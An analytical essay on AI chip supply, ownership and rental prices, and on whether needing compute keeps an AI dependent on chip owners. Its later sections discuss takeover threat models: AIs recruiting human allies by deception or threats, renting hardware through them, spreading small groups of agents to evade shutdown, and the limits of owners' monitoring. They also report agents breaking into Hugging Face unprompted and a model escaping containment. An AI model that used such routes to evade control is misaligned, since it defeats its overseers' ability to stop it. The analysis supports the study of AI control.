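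Li and Bye's warning that there may be too little paid work for all the agents is compatible with a shortage of tokens, because token use and revenue are growing at different rates. If token use grows tenfold a year while revenue grows fivefold, the average token earns half as much each year. Customers can then run short of tokens at current prices even if the companies that build data centers never earn back what they spent on them. The warning also concerns chips that will ship through 2027, many of which were not yet running in 2026.

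A shortage of computing power changes which models people use. Suppose a law firm uses a frontier model to draft contracts and sort its mail. If the price doubles, the firm may keep the frontier model for the contracts, where a mistake is expensive, and use a smaller model for the mail. Smaller models need so much less hardware per agent that a shortage can increase the total number of agents.

The firm may not lose much by switching, because small models keep catching up. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks in spring 2026 as GPT-5 did in August 2025. Epoch AI expects this to keep ordinary users from being priced out, while the largest models are used for work that justifies their cost. Coding is the obvious candidate for such work, and Nvidia, citing OpenRouter's data, reports that programming grew from 11% to about 50% of AI queries in 2025.

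### What holds back the supply of chips

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and a processor made with the most advanced manufacturing methods. It also needs advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move between them quickly. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main kind of advanced packaging, but about 12% of its advanced processors.

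Chip designers could therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They had almost nobody left to outbid for memory or packaging, so the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as manufacturers added capacity for both. Using the midpoint of each estimate, capacity for the main type of packaging grew 2.6-fold in 2024, from about 14,500 wafers a month to 37,500, and 1.9-fold in 2025, to 70,000. The value of the memory market also grew about 1.9-fold in 2025. Computing power grew faster than either because each new chip did more arithmetic.

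In late 2026, memory was probably the tightest of these limits. Li and Bye, writing in October, treat memory as the bottleneck on chip production through 2027, but they rely partly on the 2025 analysis, which found packaging about equally scarce. They add that building data centers could delay the use of chips that have already shipped.

A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had reached the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, twice as much as Anthropic's site in New Carlisle. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

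Money may become a limit too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings, and each of these depends on confidence that AI will be profitable.

### Forecasts to 2030

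The most detailed forecast of these physical limits dates from 2024. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked how large a training run one company could carry out by 2030. They assumed that it would last two to nine months and that the company could gather 10% to 40% of the available chips and power. They estimated what each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
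|---|---|
| Power, one site of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many US sites linked together | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within the calculation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing. Data and latency limit only training, while power and chips also determine how many copies can run.

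The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents for one company's training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. If that company had 10% to 40% of the world's supply, the world would have 250 million to 1 billion at the central estimate.

The current growth rate leads to a similar number. If the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 grow 2.5-fold a year, there will be nearly 600 million in January 2030. At one to four agents per recent chip, that much computing power could run roughly 240 to 940 million agents as demanding as the frontier agents of 2026. Epoch AI's May 2026 projection, which continues 3.4-fold annual growth until 2032, implies about 2 billion H100-equivalents by January 2030. That is twice the top of the range derived from the 2024 forecast, and it looks too high now that sales growth has slowed.

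Even 600 million H100-equivalents would be hard to power. Chips in early 2026 drew about 700 watts per H100-equivalent, and Sevilla and colleagues found that energy efficiency had improved 28% a year. If that continues, 600 million will need about 150 gigawatts in 2030, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is nearly a third of average US electricity generation in 2023.

The 2024 forecast was for much less power. It was based on US data center capacity growing about 15% a year, from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 of those going to other uses and 30 to AI. That now looks too low, since AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. Companies can also build their own gas or solar plants in three to five years. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that power infrastructure for a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that could afford the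 chips could probably afford the electricity, if it ordered the plants early enough.

Better chips may also let each gigawatt support more agents than the 28% figure suggests, because that figure measures only arithmetic. Nvidia says Rubin racks can produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks when each agent receives 160 tokens a second. At that speed, older racks have to use small, inefficient batches, so slower agents would gain less. But even a fivefold improvement would let a data center that can't get more electricity run five times as many agents by replacing its chips.

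## Who owns the chips, and who decides what runs on them?

Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself.

The latest full breakdown is for the end of 2025, when chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents:

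| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 4.7 million | 24% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It includes xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, and smaller cloud companies that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave. By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers' share had risen from 63% in early 2024.

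All these figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the totals, most ranges run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia's chips and least certain for Amazon's. The totals include chips from the date of delivery, though installation can take months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were working at the end of 2025.

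The stock of chips has probably more than doubled since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the big chip designers combined had sold in the previous few years. The owners' shares of the total may have changed too.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the word "owner" loosely, assigning chips to companies without strict legal tests. Outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centers and will partly own Meta's Hyperion. A company can also pledge its chips as security for a loan, which gives the lender a claim on them if the company can't repay it.

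### The developers who use them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
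| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million chips, or 22% to 30% of those then working, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate in May. All five developers together used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%.

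Much of the remaining computing power runs systems other than the best-known models. Meta uses large AI models to select which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Google says about half of its computing power for AI goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use Google's own models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, therefore can't use most of the chips Google owns.

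The number of agents depends heavily on whether we count chips by owner or by user. If one recent Nvidia chip counts as 2.5 H100s and runs one to four frontier agents, Google's chips could run 2 to 8 million agents, and the chips OpenAI was using could run 0.7 to 2.8 million. Both estimates are on the high side, because many of the chips are older and developers need some of them for training.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is growing. Epoch AI illustrated this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They would then use 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five, even if they owned none of the chips.

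### What owners and renters each control

A cloud company that rents out chips still controls the building, where its staff run the electricity, cooling and network and replace broken machines. The company can stop a customer's work in minutes by cutting the power or the connection, even if the contract forbids it. The customer chooses the software, and so decides which models run, how many instances run and what they work on. The company can measure how much power and network traffic the customer uses, but it may know little about what the instances are doing.

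Standard cloud contracts let the owner suspend a customer who breaks the usage rules, threatens the system's security or doesn't pay. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts and keep most of the terms confidential, so outsiders rarely know how much notice an owner has to give a developer before suspending it.

Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, according to its filing to sell shares to the public (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is nearly 15 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, although its revenue is growing very fast. Anthropic must pay much of the $475 billion even if demand falls and it doesn't use the chips, while its own customers can mostly cut back or leave with little or no notice.

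About $390 billion of the total goes to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Renting from several owners limits what any one of them can do to Anthropic, but Anthropic still depends heavily on each. At the end of 2025, Amazon's site in New Carlisle held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, about 40% of the computing power Anthropic was using. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center (another 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX and Google both build models that compete with Anthropic's.

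Moving to another owner can also mean moving to a different kind of chip. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on TPUs. Engineers have to rework software tuned for TPUs before it runs well on Nvidia's chips, so Anthropic couldn't quickly shift all that work elsewhere. But the choice of companies it can rent from is widening. In October 2026, Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs, and OpenAI said it planned to buy some.

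Sometimes the owner of the chips also runs the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Microsoft decides how many instances of the models to run, and could keep them running for a while even if OpenAI's own systems went down. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most.

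The chain may include more companies. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. A law firm's agent might therefore depend on the company that built the software, the model's developer, Microsoft, a smaller cloud company and that cloud company's lenders. Most of them could interrupt the agent, but only the company that runs the site can physically turn off the machine.

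### The suppliers behind the owners

The hyperscalers also depend on suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A customer that Nvidia refused to supply could try Google, Amazon or AMD, but all four designers use the same manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC has most of its factories in Taiwan and makes about 90% of the world's advanced processors.

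TSMC relies on others too. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.

How soon a refusal would affect chip deliveries depends on where in this chain it happened. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and joins it to its memory about 8 weeks before. If TSMC closed completely, chips that had already been through both steps would keep arriving for about two months. If it stopped making processors but kept joining them to memory, deliveries could last about four months. A cut in memory supplies would take at least two months to reduce deliveries, and longer if buyers had stockpiles.

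A refusal by ASML would take even longer to have an effect. Chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, so at first they would only lose the ability to expand. But those machines need spare parts and maintenance, and if ASML withheld these, production would eventually fall too.

None of these suppliers can stop installed chips from running just by withholding new ones. AI chips generally last several years, so if all production ended tomorrow, the world could keep running about as many agents as it does today, and better software might raise the number. For a single company that lost its supply, the bigger problem would be falling behind its competitors. If everyone else's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would drop to 40% of the original after one year and 16% after two. Its chips would also become outdated for training. For leading designs since Nvidia's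 V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, lost its suppliers when US rules cut it off from TSMC and from foreign high-bandwidth memory. It had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of TSMC-made chips and foreign memory, and it still made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will probably make 1.5 million chips that year, but half will use slower memory because fast memory is scarce. The 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

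If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, also can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which limits how much computing power fits on each chip. The cutoff took years to have its full effect, and Huawei kept making chips throughout.

Suppliers also depend on their customers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI. China has some power over chipmaking materials as well. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers use. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

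### What governments can do

Governments have authority over these companies and the land the data centers stand on. The United States has the most authority, because 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. About 10% has ended up in China.

The Chinese figure is twice the 5% in the table of owners, and smuggling probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the million or so that Chinese companies bought openly gives a little under 9% of the world total. Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2.

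The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, and partly relaxed them later that year. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that US officials granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved chips could nearly double what Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025, but the records, which a congressional committee released in November 2026, list them as "Approved, not shipped".

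Beijing has its own reasons to keep American chips out, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

The two governments' rules about location can contradict each other. According to Tom's Hardware, regulators require Chinese customers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Without an exemption, a company that obeyed both rules couldn't use an H200 anywhere.

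Renting chips abroad gets around much of this. Epoch AI notes that US controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centers outside China, subject to sanctions checks and limits on how the chips are used. A Chinese developer can therefore run its agents on chips that it could not legally import. But those agents depend on a foreign owner and a foreign government, either of which could cut off access without seizing anything in China.

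Inside its own borders, a government can do more than control sales. A court can order a company to shut down a service, and police can enter a data center. In emergencies, governments often have wider powers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews every few years, US presidents have required companies to put government orders ahead of others. President Biden used the act in an October 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025. It is less clear how far the act would let a president take over chips that a developer was already renting.

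If an American company owns a data center abroad, two governments may be able to stop what runs there. The host country can send police or cut off the electricity, and the United States can order the company to shut the site down remotely. Each government can do this only if it knows where the chips are, which is one reason smuggled chips matter out of proportion to their number.

### Chips outside the large owners' control

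About a quarter of the world's AI computing power belongs to neither the five hyperscalers nor Chinese companies. Even a small part of it could run many agents. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips ran 384 DeepSeek agents. The chips cost roughly $40,000 each, or about $320,000 for all eight, which a medium-sized business could afford.

At the same density, a million agents would need about 2,600 servers. Their 21,000 chips would cost more than $800 million and draw about 40 megawatts. That is far beyond a private individual's means, but the chips would amount to only about 1% of the computing power in the "everyone else" row of the table. A rich company or a small state could assemble a large AI workforce without renting from a hyperscaler, if an open model were good enough and Nvidia agreed to sell the chips.

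Epoch AI's totals leave out ordinary home computers. If 100 million of these have graphics cards that average a twentieth to a tenth of an H100's arithmetic speed, together they equal 5 to 10 million H100s. That is a quarter to a half of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Most of this computing power is hard to use for large models because each card has too little memory. If each weight takes half a byte, a card with 8 gigabytes can hold a model with about 12 billion weights and still have some room for the KV cache. The best consumer cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes, enough for 40 to 55 billion weights. The strongest open models are much bigger:

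| Open model | Weights | Memory for the weights | 32-gigabyte cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 12 billion | 6 gigabytes | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 gigabytes | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 44 |

These numbers don't include the instances' working data, so a real system would need a few more cards. A determined hobbyist could put 20 of them in one room and run a handful of agents on Kimi K2.6.

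Linking cards in different homes works much less well. If 16 homes each hold a sixteenth of Kimi K2.6, every token has to pass through all of them in turn. If each trip over the internet takes 20 milliseconds, an instance writes only about 3 tokens a second. The homes could keep their cards busy by serving many instances in rotation, which might suit work that isn't urgent. But the system would also have to cope with people switching off their computers or starting a game.

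The owners of these cards also need a model to run. They can download Kimi or DeepSeek and use it for as long as the hardware lasts, and neither the developer nor a cloud company can take it back. To run a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2 on private hardware, they would have to steal its weights.

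## Does the need for compute make an AI depend on the owners' cooperation?

The argument that an AI's need for compute keeps it in check has five steps:

1. A very large project needs the work of a great many people.
2. An AI could replace those people with copies of itself.
3. Every copy needs compute.
4. Compute is scarce, and somebody else owns it.
5. An AI with a very large project therefore needs the owners' cooperation.

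The same argument applies to a person who plans to use AI workers in place of human ones.

The strongest part of the argument is that copies need compute all the time. A general's supporters have done most of their work once the general is in power, and Forethought warns that a ruler could then replace even close allies with AI. Nobody could discard the chips this way, because a copy stops as soon as its chip loses power. The owners can therefore withdraw their cooperation at any time, even after the project has succeeded.

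Copies might also need robots, since much of the work of a state or an army is physical. Forethought's study assumes AI that can control robots as well as do office work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring that below $1. An AI that needed robots and factories would depend on the people who owned them, as well as on the owners of the compute.

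However, an AI needs only some of the owners to cooperate. If one company refuses to rent out its chips, the AI can try another, so refusing keeps the AI from getting chips only if most owners do it. Their cooperation can also be as limited as renting out a machine, which is a much smaller commitment than joining a conspiracy.

### Tenants and followers

A would-be ruler usually has to persuade people. An officer asked to join a plot has to be told something about it, and can then report it. Soldiers can still refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Many people a government relies on, such as tax clerks, work for their wages and may not care about its aims, but they can see what their own work is for. A clerk told to list journalists for arrest may warn the journalists.

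A company that rents out chips needs to be sure that the customer will pay and keep to the contract, but it doesn't have to share the customer's aims or even know what they are. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis' study of the rental market, reports that AI developers rent their largest clusters for four or five years and usually take the bare machines, since their own engineers can run everything else. SemiAnalysis has also heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting them, so the company that can cut the power may never deal with the people whose agents are running.

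An AI can't sign a lease because the law doesn't treat it as a person, so a person or company would have to sign instead. Human allies could do this, and Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that AIs might recruit them through deception, threats or a sincere promise to treat them well later. Any of these allies could have second thoughts, but a handful might be enough to rent hardware for thousands of copies.

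On the other hand, each owner has far more power than any follower. One clerk who resigns hardly affects a government, while a company that rents out 100,000 chips can stop everything running on them at once. Replacing people with copies therefore exchanges many weak vetoes for a few strong ones. A few companies are easier to pay, deceive or threaten than a whole population, but they can act much faster if they decide to.

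### What an agent earns and what its chips cost

An AI could buy the owners' cooperation if its work earned more than its hardware cost. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 a software engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for an hour spent finding a fault in a program. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for such a task, which cost $1 to $10, or at most a fifth as much as the engineer.

Rental prices are a more direct and more recent measure of the hardware's cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent of Nvidia's B300 chip at $10.85 an hour in late November 2026. If the chip runs one to four frontier agents, each agent costs between $2.70 and $11 an hour. A DeepSeek agent, which shares the chip with 47 others, costs 23 cents an hour.

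The agent's earnings depend on how much work it does in that hour. At 35 tokens a second, it writes 126,000 tokens. If newer models need as many tokens as GPT-5 did for an hour of human work, the agent does between an eighth of an hour and an hour and a quarter of human work. At the engineer's pay, that is worth between $6 and $126. The agent may not cover its rent at the low end of this range, but it could cover it many times over at the high end.

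Take a case in the middle, in which an hour of human work is worth $75 and takes 400,000 tokens. The agent then produces about $24 worth of work an hour. If two such agents share a chip, this is what happens as the rent rises:

| Rent per chip, per hour | Cost per frontier agent | Left over from $24 | Cost per DeepSeek agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $5.50 | $18.50 | $0.23 |
| $22 | $11 | $13 | $0.46 |
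| $44 | $22 | $2 | $0.92 |
| $55 | $27.50 | a loss of $3.50 | $1.15 |

The frontier agent can still cover its rent if the rent rises fourfold, but not if it rises fivefold. The cheaper agents each need to earn much less. A chip brings in $48 whether it runs two frontier agents that earn $24 each or 48 DeepSeek agents that earn $1 each. In a shortage, the best model won't necessarily get the chips, because many weaker agents doing simple work might be able to pay just as much.

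These earnings are probably too high. Customers won't pay a human wage for work that several AI companies can sell them for less, and Epoch AI's trials on its own tasks suggest that somebody often has to fix the AI's work. If the frontier agent could charge only a fifth of the engineer's rate, it would earn less than $5 an hour and couldn't pay even the current rent.

### What a shortage does to rents

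Rents on AI chips have already risen during a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected the H100 to get much cheaper to rent as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the $2.74 figure for October 2026. The two measures differ somewhat, but together they suggest that the H100, released in 2022, cost about 60% more to rent than it had a year earlier.

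SemiAnalysis argues that rents could rise much further before they put customers off, because AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. It sells data on rents and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits when people take the market seriously. That return also comes from the uses customers have chosen so far, which are probably the most valuable ones, so the next million agents would do less valuable work.

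Chip rents and agents' earnings should move closer together as the number of agents grows. More agents debugging programs, for example, lower the price of debugging and raise the demand for chips. If nothing else changed, this would go on until the last agent to get a chip earned barely enough to rent it. Most of the gains would then go to the chips' owners. An AI in this position would depend heavily on the owners, but they would also profit greatly from it, which would give them a strong reason to leave it running.

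The owners' bargaining power also changes with the market, because an owner with idle machines is less likely to turn a customer away or ask awkward questions. In spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies could choose among customers and demand larger upfront payments. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 5.7% in one week, although the B200's rose.

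High rents also encourage tenants to become owners. Based on figures for Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, a complete data center costs about $125,000 per recent Nvidia chip. At $10.85 an hour, the rent on one chip would cover this in about 16 months, excluding electricity and staff. A tenant with enough money would do better to build its own data center, if it could wait about two years and suppliers would sell it the chips.

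### Could one developer outbid everyone else?

*Counting AGIs* assumes that the developer of the first human-level AI would run it on about as much compute as it used for training. The paper argues that rival companies would be competing for the remaining chips, and that if a government ran the project, it would keep the AI off outside machines for security. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that this restriction would not last long.

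Byrnes imagines that Company A has an AI that can do any remote job as well as a highly skilled person, and that Company C rents out chips. Since Company A can turn computing power directly into revenue, it can pay more for Company C's chips than any ordinary customer. It spends the revenue on more chips, which bring in more revenue, until its AI runs on most of the world's compute. If Company B has an equally good AI, the two companies bid against each other, and Company C's chips end up running human-level AI whichever company wins.

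In the rent example, a developer earns $48 an hour from each chip and pays $11 in rent, so if it spends everything on rent, it can afford over four times as many chips the next month. Starting with 100,000 chips, it could afford more than 8 million after three months, which is about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. It couldn't rent that many, because long before then it would run out of customers and available chips, and rents would rise sharply.

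Another participant in the discussion raised two of these obstacles. The AI brings in money only as fast as customers decide to buy its work, and most customers wouldn't have human-level AI to speed up that decision. Company C also has contracts with other tenants. In the first round of buying, the developer would still have to bid against ordinary customers, so it would probably get only a small fraction of the world's chips. By the time it could outbid everyone, its AI would already have transformed the economy.

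The estimators largely agreed with this. They expected the developer to obtain more compute over time, but didn't think the pace was obvious. They also thought progress might stall around human level, for instance because governments imposed a pause or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. Byrnes replied that most of these events would only delay the next model. A war that stopped chip production wouldn't prevent a company from running an existing model on the chips already installed.

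The rental market supports the critics' view of the first few months. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals last six months or longer, and that by spring 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A developer arriving then with unlimited money would have had to wait or buy out another customer's rental. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity for existing ones. Since even the largest user of AI compute had to turn away paying customers, money evidently can't buy chips at short notice.

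Over a year or two, contracts would be less of an obstacle. If they last three years on average and expire at a steady rate, and the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, then for every 100 chips at the start of the year, about 33 come off contract and 150 new ones are added. By the end of the year, about 183 of the 250 chips could go to new tenants, but only if nobody has reserved them and the owners don't keep them for their own use, which are both big conditions. However, if the price is high enough, tenants can sublet even the chips they have under contract. The contract then determines who profits but has little effect on which programs run.

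Rival developers that own chips could still refuse to rent them out, since Google and Meta wouldn't want to help another company take over their business. So far, though, competition hasn't stopped Google or SpaceX from renting computing power to Anthropic. Byrnes is therefore probably right about where a human-level AI would end up running, although, as his critics argue, it would take longer than his example suggests. The owners in his example lose nothing by cooperating. They rent to the highest bidder, as they do now, without having to decide whether the world should contain that many AI workers.

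### How many copies does the project need?

An AI can't count on getting most of the world's chips, but it may need far fewer. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, each usually fewer than 1,000 soldiers, when these could stop the rest of the army from intervening. The plotters didn't need to replace the whole state on the first day, since most officials kept working for whoever was in charge.

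The cost of running a group of agents depends on its size and on the model. These figures assume a rent of $10.85 per chip and agents that work around the clock:

| Agents | Chips, frontier model | Rent per year | Chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 to 100 | $2.4 to $9.5 million | 8 (one server) | $760,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 to 10,000 | $240 to $950 million | 210 | $20 million |
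| 1 million | 250,000 to 1 million | $24 to $95 billion | 21,000 | $2 billion |

A million frontier agents would need about as many chips as the largest known data centers contain. Only a few companies in the world could supply that many, and each would know who its biggest customers were, so the user couldn't hide from the owners. A hundred agents would need no more chips than a medium-sized business might rent, and the owner would have little reason to notice them. The need for compute can therefore act as a check on replacing a national workforce, but it is hardly any check on a project that a hundred very capable agents could carry out.

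A project may also need many agents for only a short time. The 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof worked for 88 hours. If each used as much hardware as a typical frontier agent, renting the chips would have cost between $2 million and $10 million. A rich person or a large criminal organisation could afford that.

Karnofsky also argues that AIs acting for themselves wouldn't need most of the world's hardware at first. A modest amount that humans couldn't shut down might be enough to run a large population of AIs, which could then earn money, do research and recruit more helpers. This would work only if the first group were productive enough to grow. Today's agents often can't finish an ordinary office task without help, so a hundred of them would achieve little. A hundred copies of an AI that matched the best human scientists would be much more dangerous, even if each copy used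 no more hardware than one of today's agents.

### Would the owners notice, agree and act?

The owners' ability to switch off an AI protects people only if the owners realise that something is wrong. A cloud company usually has little information to judge this by. The developer running the model can read what its agents write, but even developers don't see everything. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had instructed them to target it.

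In spring 2026, METR examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but couldn't have made them highly robust against monitoring and shutdown. It adds that this robustness would probably increase substantially within months. The four companies gave METR access to private information, but each could have left the exercise silently and could ask METR to remove details. METR stands by its conclusions, though by late 2026 they were more than half a year old.

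A developer can stop an AI quickly once someone has decided to. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that connects every job running models on the company's research machines and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In that time, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces about two pages of text. If the control system breaks down, the models stop, so disabling it would not keep them running.

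The 35 seconds start when somebody makes the decision, which may come long after the first warning. The system also covers only OpenAI's research machines. It wouldn't stop the instances of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, or any copy of an open model. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring and blocking to protect against misuse by customers, which it outlines in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

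*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. This is evidence that developers will sometimes stop their own work despite commercial pressure. But pausing the training of a future model is easier than switching off one that millions of people are paying to use.

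Switching off a large site would be expensive. At October's rent for an H100, the computing power at New Carlisle would be worth about $46 million a day. The owner might also have to pay compensation if the alarm turned out to be false. Customers would suffer too, especially if hospitals, banks and power companies relied heavily on the site's agents. A company that thinks there is a 20% chance that something is wrong might therefore wait for more evidence, which would give the AI more time.

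If several companies are running the AI, all of them may need to act. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint pause with rival developers in September 2026, but that they could find it difficult to agree. Each company would worry that the others would keep going and take its customers. Governments could partly solve this problem by ordering everyone to stop, at least in their own countries.

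Karnofsky doubts that being able to unplug servers should reassure anyone for long. He compares AIs to a population on the brink of revolution, which mostly behaves itself until it sees a chance to win. People might see isolated warning signs, but by the time the danger was obvious, the AIs might have their own hardware and human allies. His case is strongest if AIs everywhere cooperate, including those that people use to watch the others, but he assumes this cooperation in order to ask what would follow from it. If the AIs have different goals, or if some report the rest, the owners have a much better chance of acting in time.

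Owners can therefore shut down an AI most reliably when the danger is large, obvious and confined to a few sites, because a few people can then stop it within minutes. They are least able to stop a small group of agents spread across hardware with many different owners, and least likely to stop an AI so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

### What if the owners are the ones with ambitions?

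The owners of computing power might stop someone else's project, but a company that owns its chips and builds its own models doesn't need another chip owner's consent for its own projects. If its AI can also replace its employees, its leaders may need fewer people's consent than the leaders of any large organisation in the past.

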